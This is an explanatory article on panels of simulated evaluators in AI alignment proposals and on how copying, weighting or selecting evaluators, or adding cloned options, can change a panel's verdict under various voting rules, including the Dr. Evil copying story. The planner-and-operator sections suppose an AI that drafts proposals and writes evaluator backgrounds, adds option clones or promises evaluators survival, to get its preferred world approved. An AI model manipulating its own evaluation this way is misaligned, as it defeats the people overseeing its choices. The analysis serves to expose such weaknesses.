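# Copying, weighting and choosing simulated evaluators: how the makeup of a panel changes its verdict

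## Panels of simulated people and who decides their makeup

A simulated evaluator is a computer model of a person that reads descriptions of possible futures, or worlds, and ranks or scores them. The person may be real, or an idealized version of someone real who is better informed and has had more time to think. Several proposals for directing very capable AI systems use a panel of many such evaluators and combine their verdicts into one with an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure such as a vote or an average. The subject lies between AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences.

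Panels may need simulated people because actual people may be unable to do the judging. Developers have trained chatbots largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligent systems, told Daniel Filan in a July 2023 interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that this method "won't scale" because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. A proposal for the next few centuries of civilization would be far harder to rate than a chatbot's answer. Conitzer goes further and worries that human concepts may be too limited to give a superintelligent system useful guidance. In his fable, humans serve ants, but only at tasks the ants can conceive of, such as building bridges and defending the nest,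 so the humans never get to investigate the world scientifically.

A simulated person could, in principle, do a year's reading in an afternoon, and thousands could do so at once. But someone has to decide which people to simulate, how many times to run each, and how much each verdict counts. Those decisions can change the panel's verdict even when every evaluator judges honestly and none changes its mind.

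### Three proposals

The oldest and most ambitious of the three is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent system work out humankind's volition in the same sense. The system would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up farther together, and would act where those wishes agree. In Arbital's later and plainer restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the system does what most existing humans would predictably want in common after such an extrapolation.

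For Yudkowsky, agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. He was revising the scheme as he wrote, and by the end of the essay he regarded these rules as suggestions for a later stage, not as fixed parts of the starting procedure. The scheme also might not contain a literal panel. The system would extrapolate a whole population, and Yudkowsky left open whether anything like individual votes would appear in the calculation.

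He was quite definite, however, about who counts. The starting base is the billions of humans alive today, and the extrapolated majority may later decide whether to admit chimpanzees. The programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. He disliked giving wiser and kinder people more weight, which he said "smacks of disenfranchisement", and he thought programmers who wrote their own test of wisdom into the system would be taking over the world by proxy.

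He also discussed what the programmers might do if the first result looked terrible, such as extrapolating instead from an idealized generic human or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He compared searching through such alternatives for one that suits the programmer to gerrymandering, the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. He would tolerate about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but objected to sixteen. A free choice among *k* panels with different verdicts gives up to log₂ *k* bits of influence, so three panels give about 1.6 and sixteen give 4. The measure is rough, but it shows that someone can steer the outcome by choosing among electorates, without changing any votes.

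Nobody could have built any of this in 2004. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, described a method that a small team could attempt with the language models of the day, and presented it as a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's goal. He based it on the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a contested question, argue about it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is too much to spend on each of the millions of small value-laden questions an AI developer faces about how its system should behave.

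Leike's procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions on which reasonable people differ because of their values.
2. It pays people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions with the help of an AI assistant, and records what they write, along with a page or two from each about the experiences and convictions that shaped them.
3. It trains a language model to imitate each participant, given that participant's background text.
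4. For a new question, it runs the model many times with different backgrounds, lets the simulated participants deliberate, and aggregates their conclusions.

Leike calls these runs copies of the model, but they are different evaluators because each has a different background. For counting votes, a copied evaluator is a second run with the same background that the rule counts as another evaluator.

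Leike imagined a button beside each chatbot answer that would let a user contest it and set off a simulated mini-public. He meant the procedure to supplement human decisions, not replace them. He acknowledged that its fairness depends mainly on the aggregation rule and the choice of backgrounds. The model can even simulate members of groups that have no actual members. Leike thought this made the process more inclusive, but it also means that the supply of possible evaluators has no natural limit. He suggested rerunning the deliberation with different participants to check how much the verdict changes. This would show whether the verdict depends on who takes part, but not which panel had the right membership.

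Both schemes depend on whether a model can stand in for a particular person. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this, using records from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques in the participants' place.

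Jarrett and colleagues considered a representative good if the group reached an outcome worth as much to the participants as the one they would have reached themselves, even if the representative did not reproduce its person's words. When trained models replaced one participant or the whole group, the revised statements lost little or no estimated value. Untrained models did clearly worse. However, the value estimates came from another model rather than the participants, and the representatives wrote only the critiques, while people still provided the initial opinions. The researchers intend the technique for testing decision procedures in simulation, not for making decisions without people.

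When a model wrote just one of a group's critiques, the revised statements were about equally close to the originals whichever model wrote it, as judged by a separate model. Even the weakest model fell only 13% short of the ceiling, but the shortfall for the weakest grew to 30% when models wrote all the critiques. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the small effect of a single replacement to the mediator, which tends to disregard outlying critiques. If they are right, this protection would probably fail against copying, because a view repeated often enough is no longer an outlier.

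### Planner and operator

All of these schemes involve two roles that are easy to confuse, the planner and the operator. The planner is the system that proposes the worlds, and it may prefer one of them. The operator decides which evaluators to run, how often, and with what weight. In the British experiment, the mediator was a limited planner, since it wrote the statements that people then judged, and the researchers were the operators. In Leike's contested-answer case, the chatbot is the planner and the company that owns it is the operator.

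Keeping the jobs separate does not make the operator neutral. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes direct alignment, where an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which accounts for the system's effects on larger groups and on society. A panel could be directly aligned with its operator while leaving out most of the people the decision affects.

One system can be both planner and operator. This is almost the case in Yudkowsky's scheme, where the same process extrapolates everyone's wishes and acts on them, although the programmers fix the starting base. It could also happen through ordinary delegation, if a company has too many decisions to assemble each panel by hand and asks its most capable model to write the backgrounds. If that model also drafted the proposals, it now does both jobs. It may have no wish to cheat, but if it prefers one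 world, it can write backgrounds that get that world approved, and every individual verdict on record will still be genuine.

The operator can influence the verdict by copying an evaluator, changing an evaluator's weight, adding new evaluators, or leaving some out. None of these changes what any evaluator thinks. The property that voting theorists call clone independence addresses a different problem, that of proposing several nearly identical worlds.

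### The basic rules and a nine-evaluator example

How much these powers achieve depends on the aggregation rule. Six basic notions are enough to begin with:

- **Majority:** of two worlds, the one that more than half of the evaluators rank higher wins.
- **Pairwise winner:** this is a world that beats each of the others by majority in a head-to-head comparison; some panels produce none.
- **Plurality:** the world with the most first places wins, even if it has fewer than half of them.
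- **Borda count:** with three worlds, each evaluator gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last, and the highest total wins.
- **Mean:** each evaluator scores every world, and the world with the highest average score wins.
- **Median:** each evaluator again scores every world, but the world with the highest middle score wins, so that it matters less how extreme the scores at either end are.

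Take a panel of nine evaluators who judge three worlds, A, B and C.

| Evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A wins under plurality voting, with 4 first places against 3 for B and 2 for C. But five of the nine evaluators put A last, so A loses to both B and C by 5 to 4. B also beats C by 7 to 2, which makes B the pairwise winner. B wins the Borda count too, with 12 points (4 from the first group, 6 from the second and 2 from the third) against 8 for A and 7 for C.

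The mean and the median need scores, not just rankings. If every evaluator scores the worlds 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference, the mean is the Borda total divided by nine and B wins again, while the median puts B and C level at 1 and A at 0. If the four supporters of A instead score it 10 and all other scores stay the same, A's total rises to 40 against 12 for B, and A wins on the mean. A's median is still 0. The choice of rule can therefore decide between A and B even when the makeup of the panel stays the same.

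All six rules are anonymous, meaning that they ignore which evaluator gave which verdict. Anonymity normally guarantees equal treatment, but when an operator can run panel members at will, it also makes weighting an evaluator equivalent to copying it. An anonymous rule depends only on how many evaluators submitted each ranking, here 4, 3 and 2. Giving an evaluator a whole-number weight *w* adds *w* to the count for its ranking instead of 1. Running that evaluator *w* times, as the original and *w* − 1 copies, also adds *w*, so the verdict must be the same. For example, if the operator gives one of the three evaluators who favour B a weight of 3, or leaves all weights at 1 and runs that evaluator two more times, the counts become 4, 5 and 2, and plurality picks B instead of A. The same argument applies to scores.

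Fractional weights add little to what copying can do, because all six notions depend only on proportions. Giving one evaluator a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of 1 has the same effect as running that evaluator three times and the others twice. Leaving an evaluator out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A promise to weight all evaluators equally therefore does little to constrain the operator unless it also limits how often they may run each one. Whether a person who really existed in a trillion copies would deserve a trillion votes is a moral question that this arithmetic does not settle.

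Copying an evaluator is equivalent to giving it a weight of 2 only if the copy returns the same verdict as the original and does nothing except vote. Language models often answer with some randomness, so a second run may rank the worlds differently, which makes the effect of adding a copy less predictable than that of doubling the weight. In a procedure like Leike's, where the participants argue before they decide, a copy can also give an evaluator more influence than a doubled weight would, because the copy speaks in the discussion and may win over others.

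## Copied worlds and copied evaluators are different problems

Voting theorists have closely studied what happens when someone adds near-duplicates of an option to the ballot. Some voting rules are guaranteed to give essentially the same result as before. An operator who adopts one of these rules is protected against copied worlds, but copying evaluators can still change the verdict.

### Option clones

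*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with an election for class treasurer, in which Tideman, then twelve, stood against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If each girl's supporters ranked the other girl second, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

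In the vocabulary of panels, Tideman's definition runs as follows. A set of two or more worlds, but not all of them, is a set of clones if no evaluator ranks an outside world between two members of the set or level with any of them. A rule has clone independence if two conditions hold whenever someone removes one clone from the ballot:

1. Some member of the clone's set wins after the removal if and only if some member won before it.
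2. A world outside the set wins after the removal if and only if it won before.

Read backwards, the same conditions cover the addition of clones.

The definition depends only on rankings, not on what the worlds contain. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) points out that two extremists from opposite ends of politics are clones if every voter puts both at the bottom. In the panel of nine, four evaluators rank the worlds A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A. Nobody puts A between B and C, so B and C are clones. Plurality picks A because B and C split the vote, as Michelle and Charlotte did. If the planner withdraws C, B wins by 5 to 4.

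Under the Borda count, clones can help each other instead. Suppose a planner that prefers A adds A′ and A″, two slightly worse versions that every evaluator ranks immediately below A. With five worlds on the ballot, a first place is worth 4 points. A gets 16 points from its four supporters and 10 from the other five evaluators, for a total of 26, while B gets 4 + 12 + 6 = 22. Each clone gives A one extra point from each of the nine evaluators, but gives B one only from each of the five who rank B above A. B therefore leads 12 to 8 without clones, ties at 17 with one, and loses with two.

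A planner that writes the proposals itself could produce such variants with almost no effort. Berker and colleagues make the same point about the outputs of AI models and add that standard forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback implicitly use the Borda count.

### Three rules with clone independence

Tideman devised the ranked pairs rule to deal with clones. It works in four steps:

1. For every pair of worlds, count how many evaluators prefer each one, and note the margin.
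2. List the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and fix the order that the majority prefers for each pair, skipping any pair whose order would contradict those already fixed.
4. Declare the world at the top of the resulting ranking the winner.

On the panel of nine, B beats C by a margin of 5, and B and C each beat A by 1. These results are consistent, so the ranking is B, C, A and B wins. The rule skips a result only when the majorities form a cycle. If the last two evaluators ranked the worlds C, A, B instead, B would beat C by 5, A would beat B by 3, and C would beat A by 1. The two larger majorities give the ranking A, B, C. The third contradicts that ranking, so the rule skips it and A wins.

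Ranked pairs always elects a pairwise winner if there is one. When the planner adds A′ and A″ to the original ballot, B beats A and both clones by 5 to 4, and C by 7 to 2, so B still wins.

Tideman proved clone independence only for cases without certain ties. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, then found an exception with seven candidates and nine voters. Several margins in it are equal, and adding one clone lets an unrelated candidate win. They fixed the rule by using a single voter's ranking to settle ties.

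The Schulze method also starts from the margins, but it uses chains of worlds in which each world beats the next. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin. A world wins if its strongest chain to each other world is at least as strong as the strongest chain back. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) proves that the method satisfies clone independence and counts more than 200 organizations that use it.

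Instant-runoff voting, which Tideman calls the alternative vote, repeatedly eliminates the world with the fewest first places and passes each of its votes to that evaluator's next remaining choice. Tideman explains that it has the property because an eliminated clone's votes go to another clone as long as one remains, so the last remaining clone holds the same votes however many clones there were at the start. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer proved that, among rules that repeatedly score the options and eliminate the worst, only this one has an independence-of-clones property.

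### Two clones against two copies

Now suppose the clones of A are off the ballot and the operator, not the planner, prefers A. The operator runs one of A's four supporters two more times, so the panel grows to eleven, six of whom rank the worlds A, B, C. A now beats both B and C by 6 to 5, which makes it the pairwise winner, so ranked pairs and the Schulze method both choose it. Instant-runoff voting also chooses A, which wins in the first round with 6 of 11 first places. On the original panel, instant-runoff eliminated C, and C's two votes gave B a 5 to 4 victory over A. Under the Borda count, however, B still beats A by 14 to 12.

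| Rule | Original panel | Two clones of A added | Two copies of an A supporter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B, 12 to 8 | **A, 26 to 22** | B, 14 to 12 |
| Ranked pairs | B, 5 to 4 | B, 5 to 4 | **A, 6 to 5** |
| Schulze method | B, 5 to 4 | B, 5 to 4 | **A, 6 to 5** |
| Instant runoff | B, 5 to 4 | B, 5 to 4 | **A, 6 to 5** |

*Scores are for A against B; bold marks a changed verdict.*

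Copying can also change the winner under the Borda count. The copied evaluator ranks A first and B second, so each run gives A two points and B one. B's lead shrinks by one point per run, and A overtakes B at the fifth copy, by 18 to 17.

Clone independence concerns ballots that have the same evaluators but different worlds. Copying an evaluator changes the panel but not the worlds. It also doesn't change which worlds are clones, because the panel already included the copy's ranking. B and C are clones on the panel of eleven, as they were on the panel of nine, so an operator who checked the ballot for clones would not detect the copying.

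Even a single copy gives A a chance of winning under ranked pairs. With ten evaluators, A ties both B and C 5 to 5. If the operator breaks the tie by following the ranking of a randomly drawn evaluator, A's chance of winning rises from zero to one half, because five of the ten prefer A to B.

### Properties that concern the number of evaluators

Other properties deal with changes in the electorate, and the simplest is homogeneity. A rule is homogeneous if repeating the whole set of rankings any number of times leaves the result unchanged. Every rule Tideman examined has this property. If the operator runs each of the nine evaluators twice, the counts double to 8, 6 and 4, and the verdict stays the same.

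Homogeneity means that only proportions matter, and selective copying changes them. For example, two extra runs of one supporter raise A's share of first places from 4 in 9 to 6 in 11. Homogeneity therefore guarantees that the number of runs makes no difference only if the operator runs every evaluator equally often.

The second property, reinforcement, requires that if two separate groups judge the same worlds and each would choose the same one, the combined group chooses it too. Population consistency is slightly weaker, but the two properties differ only when a group has more than one acceptable outcome. If the groups share any acceptable outcomes, population consistency requires those outcomes to remain acceptable when the groups merge, while reinforcement also rules out all others.

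The Borda count and plurality satisfy reinforcement because the points from two groups add up. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method fail even the weaker version. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a 1978 theorem by Young and Levenglick that no rule without randomness can both be population-consistent and always elect the pairwise winner.

Reinforcement restricts the effect of copies only when the copies, taken as a group of voters, choose the same option as the original panel. In the example, the original nine choose B under the Borda count and the two copies on their own would choose A, so reinforcement does not determine what the eleven should choose together. It does guarantee that copying an evaluator whose own choice is B cannot make B lose, but an opponent of B would not think to copy that evaluator. Plurality also satisfies reinforcement,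 yet two extra runs of one B supporter still changed its verdict from A to B.

### Maximal lotteries

A rule might still do better by combining a property about voters with one about options. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig suggest a motive for wanting both. Population consistency would discourage a central planner from strategically dividing the electorate into groups, and clone independence would discourage the same planner from adding variants of an option. (Where the two roles are separate, the operator would do the first and the planner the second.)

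Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that, under mild background conditions, no rule that avoids chance has both properties for electorates with a finite number of voters. Rules that choose by lottery can have both, such as random dictatorship, which draws one evaluator at random and adopts its first choice.

Composition consistency is a stronger form of clone independence. Like ordinary clone independence for lotteries, it requires that adding clones leave the probability of every other world unchanged. It also requires the rule to divide the clones' combined probability among them in the same proportions as if they were the only worlds on the ballot. Brandl and colleagues showed that only one rule, maximal lotteries, satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. They represent an electorate by the fraction of voters who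 hold each ranking, so their proof assumes homogeneity. Brandl and Brandt extended the result to actual numbers of voters, which suits a panel.

The rule is easiest to understand as a game. Two players each name a world without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose world the majority prefers collects the margin from the other. If there is a pairwise winner, a player should always name it. If the majorities run in a circle, any predictable choice can be beaten, and the best strategy is to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors. A maximal lottery is a way of randomizing that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Write M(x, y) for the number of evaluators who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The probabilities p must then satisfy, for every world y,

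Σₓ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0.

The circular panel from earlier includes two evaluators who rank the worlds C, A, B. On that panel, B beats C by 5, A beats B by 3 and C beats A by 1. In a circle of three, the lottery gives each world a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 5/9, B gets 1/9 and C gets 3/9. Against an opponent who always names A, the lottery loses 3 points one time in nine and gains 1 point three times in nine, so it breaks even on average.

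Copying evaluators can still change the verdict. In the original panel of nine, B is the pairwise winner, so the maximal lottery gives B a probability of 1. After one A supporter is copied, any lottery between A and B is maximal. After a second copy is added, A is the pairwise winner and has a probability of 1.

Copying an evaluator changes the odds on the circular panel. If the operator runs one of the two C supporters two more times, A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3. The probabilities become 3/11 for A, 3/11 for B and 5/11 for C. C's chance rises from 33% to 45%, and A's falls from 56% to 27%.

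Continuity, a background condition in Brandl and Brandt's theorem that goes back to Young, even requires the rule to respond to copying. If one group is combined with copies of a second group, and the same outcome is the only one chosen however many copies are added, then the second group must accept that outcome when it votes alone. If the second group is a single evaluator who would accept only A when voting alone, then B must stop being the panel's only choice once the operator adds enough copies of that evaluator.

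A rule that ignored copies but let a panel overrule one of its members would violate this condition. Brandl and Brandt say the idea behind the condition is to let overwhelmingly large groups decide the outcome. This is reasonable in an ordinary election, where a large group consists of many different people.

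## Whether a copy deserves another vote

If a large group of voters is one person run many times, its size may not be a reason to let it decide. That depends on why an evaluator's verdict counts. It might count because it is informative, because the evaluator has something at stake, or because the evaluator speaks for a person with a right to a say. We seldom have to choose between these reasons in an ordinary election, since every voter has one opinion and one life to protect, but they lead to different answers for copies.

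### Verdicts as evidence

Suppose a panel is meant to find something out, such as which world is best or what a particular person would think of a given world. A verdict then deserves weight because it gives the operator information that the other verdicts don't. If the operator can predict a second verdict with certainty from the first, the second adds no information and should get no weight.

An exact copy adds nothing in this sense if the simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a case in *Quantity of Experience*, where two identical computers run the same simulated mind in the same surroundings and go through the same sequence of states. The second machine's verdict is useful only as a check that neither machine has malfunctioned.

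More runs do help if the simulation's answers are partly random, as a language model's usually are. If a simulated person prefers A to B in 70% of runs, the majority of three independent runs will favor A 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. If the runs produce scores that vary around the person's typical score with standard deviation σ, the average of *m* independent runs has a standard error of σ/√*m*, so averaging four runs gives half the error of a single run.

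Repeated runs of one person's simulation make only that person's score more precise, so the operator should average each person's runs before combining people. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara all give world B a score of 5. The operator runs Ann's simulation five times, and it gives world A scores of 8, 6, 7, 9 and 5. Ben's and Cara's simulations run once each and give A a 2 and a 3. If the operator pools all seven scores, A averages 5.7 and beats B. If the operator first averages Ann's runs to 7, A averages 4 across the three people and B wins. A hundred more runs would make Ann's score more precise, but it would still count for a third of the result.

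Rankings need a different method. The operator can give Ann's whole vote to her most frequent ranking, or divide it among her rankings in proportion to how often each appears. Either way, the operator should fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise it could keep running Ann until the verdict it wants is ahead.

If votes were weighted only by the evidence they provide, different people would not get equal votes either. Well-informed people would get more weight, which Yudkowsky opposed, and two real people who agree only because they rely on the same source would get less.

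### Votes as protection

A vote can also protect someone from a decision made without regard for them. This reason applies to an evaluator only if its life can go well or badly and the choice of world affects how it goes. A copy that meets both conditions has its own claim to a vote, even if the operator learns nothing new from its verdict.

The first premise raises the question of whether a copy adds any experience to the world. When two brains are in identical conscious states, Bostrom calls the view that there are two experiences Duplication and the view that there is only one Unification. He defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone might be less wrong if an exact copy of their resulting brain state happened to exist elsewhere. Bostrom finds that far-fetched. He adds that the universe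 is quite likely infinite, in which case chance processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere, and under Unification nothing anyone did could add pain or pleasure to the world.

Bostrom also argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. In one of his examples, someone gradually divides a computer's circuits into two insulated sets while it runs a simulated mind. When a large enough part has been separate for long enough, it produces fragments of a second stream of experience. A rule of one vote per experience would therefore lack a clear unit.

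Even if a copy has its own experience, it may not be worth as much as the original. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines that all of humanity lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies in total, and that the organization operating them has almost run out of money. It can keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or take a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. On average, one copy survives either way, so the options are equally good under a theory that adds up the value of every copy. Dai prefers to keep one for certain, because he feels that extra identical copies add little value as long as one lives on.

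One commenter attributed this preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid gambling with money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so someone who appeals to risk aversion still has to explain why later copies are worth less. A third imagined that someone else had guaranteed that fifty more copies would survive. Indifference to the gamble then seems more reasonable, and the commenter concluded that it had been correct all along. But the example doesn't settle the question, because Dai's view also implies near-indifference in that case, since the fate of the other hundred would hardly matter with fifty copies safe.

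In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. They also think it is not obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious.

### What a simulated judge has at stake

Suppose a conscious simulated person spends what feels like a year studying the proposed worlds and gives its verdict, and then the operator deletes it. It could suffer during that year, and it might want to go on living. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that short-lived digital minds could be mentally mature, newly created and capable of very long lives. They suggest this could give such minds an especially strong claim to the resources they need to stay alive.

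But neither A nor B contains the deleted evaluator. If its welfare depends only on its experiences, its life goes equally well whichever world wins, so a vote between the two can't protect it. The operator has to protect it in other ways, such as by following rules on how to treat simulations and when to shut them down.

The answer is less clear if welfare also depends on whether a person's wishes come true. Many people care about what happens after they die, and Bostrom and Shulman think there is a plausible case that carrying out their wishes benefits the dead. A deleted evaluator might have a similar claim to having its wishes carried out, and a thousand deleted copies might have a thousand such claims, unless identical wishes count only once.

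A copy that goes on living in the chosen world has as much at stake as anyone else, because it needs hardware to run on and laws that protect it, and A may offer these while B does not. It may also stop voting like the original, because two copies who both want the same house are now rivals for it. The planner could exploit the evaluators' interest in survival by writing into world A a promise to keep them running. This would give them a real stake in the decision, but it would also bribe them to choose A.

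### Votes that belong to a person

The vote may belong to the person represented rather than to the simulation. A shareholder who cannot attend a meeting can appoint a proxy, but she doesn't gain votes by sending ten. Similarly, if a simulated evaluator is there to express what a particular person would say, running it again doesn't add another person with a right to be heard. That person still has one vote, even if the runs disagree.

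Bostrom's case for Duplication doesn't conflict with this. He deliberately leaves open whether two identical brains belong to one person or two, so there could be two experiences but only one person to represent.

There is little support for giving a second vote to an evaluator that exists only to judge. Extra runs may improve the estimate of one person's view, but that person already has a vote. The main exception is the theory that a deleted evaluator's wishes still matter. Copies that go on to live their own lives are harder cases. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. Representation requires a list of the people entitled to it, and the proxy argument doesn't settle whether such a copy belongs on that list.

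### A trillion copies of Dr. Evil

Dai turned this difficulty into a story in another LessWrong post, *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. CEV is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which in the story gives every human equal weight. A research institute is a week away from running it. Its rival, Dr. Evil, can scan his brain to make an upload, a working emulation on a computer. A trillion copies of the upload would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the total weight, but he has room for only a few hundred. He first gives each copy a unique experience, in case the procedure treats exact copies as one individual. He then compresses the copies, which are so nearly identical that together they take up little more space than one.

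Dai saw the story as evidence against the moral principle that people should get what they want, with each person given equal weight when their wants conflict. In the comments, Scott Alexander described the problem as a bug in the universe, not in CEV. He took the protection argument to its conclusion, arguing that if most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, it really does become important to give Dr. Evil what he wants.

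Alexander also suggested that the system could deter such schemes by committing to destroy the clones of anyone who tried one. Dai asked whose standard would make that an improvement if Dr. Evil already held 99% of the weight. Alexander conceded that the system might prevent later attempts but would not undo the first. A rule against copying therefore has to be in place before the copying starts.

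Another commenter thought the copies might thwart one another, because if each wanted to rule, a trillion others would object. But if Dr. Evil only wants the universe arranged in a certain way and doesn't care who rules it, all the copies will vote together.

### Dividing one vote among the copies

Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where ordinary humans could duplicate themselves at will. They expect societies would change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, anyone who made duplicates might have to share their one vote with them. They argue that if people would accept such a rule for humans, it may also be acceptable for digital minds with the same ability, so it need not discriminate against them for being digital.

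Commenters worked through the same idea in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among uploads. If a copy takes half of the original's vote, the total stays constant. If the copies start with the original's opinions, the balance of power shifts only when somebody changes their mind. With a vote of one trillionth each, Dr. Evil's copies would together have the same influence he had before.

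This does little for copies that go on to live separately. One participant asked what would happen to someone who made 100 clones if property and guaranteed income were divided along with the vote. A hundredth share might be too little to live on. A smaller vote doesn't threaten survival in the same way, but a copy that has lived its own life for thirty years may have as much at stake in a decision as any neighbour with a full vote.

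Blueberry, a commenter on Dai's story, proposed a steeper discount for clones who share the same goals. If each clone counts for a tenth as much as the one before, the total is 1 + 1/10 + 1/100 and so on, which never exceeds 10/9 of a vote. Blueberry reasoned that Dr. Evil could then gain voting weight only by giving his clones different goals, in which case they wouldn't all support him. But he could give them different trivial preferences, such as a favourite flavour of ice cream, and keep their important goals the same. The formula also requires putting the clones in order, and exact copies have no natural order.

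When copies share one vote, an operator that can alter them can change the result. In the earlier panel of nine, A leads B by 4 first places to 3. Suppose the operator makes nine altered versions of one A supporter, all of which put B first, and divides that supporter's vote equally among the ten. A then has 3.1 votes and B has 3.9, so plurality picks B. The total is still nine, but most of one person's vote now goes to an option she opposes. To prevent this, the operator would have to let only faithful versions share the vote, so someone would have to check what each version says against the person it represents.

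### Waiting for copies to diverge

Another proposal in *Ideas wanted* was to give a copy its own vote after a moderate period, once it has had time to diverge from the original. One participant compared this with children, whose parents can teach them their values but who cannot vote until they are 18. A delay would at least prevent people from gaining votes by copying themselves just before an election and merging again afterwards.

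But uploads could be designed not to diverge, and several participants expected competition to favour such uploads. A rule that copies must differ by some percentage before they can vote would be easy to game. Someone suggested withholding the vote until a copy had absorbed the values of the rest of the population, but a copy could learn to imitate those values while keeping its own. One participant argued that if the government dictated how copies must differ so that they would vote differently, it might as well abolish voting and set policy itself.

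A smoother version counts only what is new about each copy. Blueberry considered measuring this in hours of unique experience. If a person has lived 300,000 hours, a clone with one different hour would count as 1/300,000 of a person, and a trillion such clones would count as about 3.3 million people. Seven billion people with 300,000 hours each have about 2 quadrillion hours between them, so outweighing humanity would take more than 2 quadrillion clones, about 200 times the ten trillion that Blueberry feared would be enough. Dr. Evil could still gain influence by making copies, but he would need far more of them than if each copy had a full vote.

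The same measure might penalize people nobody has copied. Another commenter asked whether identical twins who grew up together would count for slightly less than two unrelated people. If votes belong to persons, the twins should count for just as much.

### A roll from before the copying

The operator could avoid measuring similarity by using a roll that predates the copying. Blueberry suggested starting with people born before a certain year, such as 2005, excluding uploads and duplicates, and letting this first electorate decide whether to admit others. Blueberry even wanted to leave out people born through IVF at first, arguing that a mistaken exclusion is easier to correct than a mistaken inclusion. The electorate can add people later, but ten trillion fraudulent members would outvote any attempt to remove them. Critics replied that this would institutionalize a prejudice. People left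 off the roll would also have to rely on the goodwill of those already on it.

A commenter on Dai's story objected to any cut-off date. A roll from 2000 favors the groups that grew fastest during the twentieth century, while moving the date back to 1900 favors those that had grown before then, and there is no obvious place to stop. The commenter asked why Dr. Evil's gain from copying should be less legitimate than these groups' gains, since earlier population growth also changed each group's share.

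Gunnar Zarncke replied that Dr. Evil multiplied himself on purpose, and that societies generally treat intended effects differently from unintended ones. Another commenter, Jiro, answered that people have also deliberately reduced other groups by mass murder, yet nobody proposes adding a few million Carthaginians to the count to make up for what Rome did. Zarncke then narrowed his claim, saying that Rome did not destroy Carthage to gain weight in this procedure and that societies eventually stop holding such acts against the descendants. He compared the procedure to a will that divides an estate among living relatives. An heir who has children after the death must provide for them from his own share, although a family trust might treat them all equally.

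The narrower claim still has trouble with innocent copying. Another commenter imagined a scientist who splits himself into trillions of branches to test hypotheses, planning to merge or discard them once he has an answer. If the procedure runs while the branches exist, he unintentionally outvotes everyone else. Dr. Evil's intent may explain why he deserves blame, but it doesn't explain why the scientist's branches should have trillions of votes. The operator would also have to establish people's motives, and Dr. Evil could easily disguise his as research.

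Alexandros, another commenter, suggested using the date when someone first introduced the idea of the procedure. Nobody could have multiplied before then to gain weight in it, so there is no need to judge motives. This gives the date a justification that 1900 and 2000 lack, but it doesn't make the population shares at that moment fair, and the cut-off objection still applies to them.

Another proposal was to drop the date and count every possible human mind, whether or not it exists. Dai answered that this requires a definition of a human mind. If the designers define it by closeness to a prototype, they can get any result they like by choosing the prototype. If they use the average of existing humans as the prototype, Dr. Evil's copies dominate the average.

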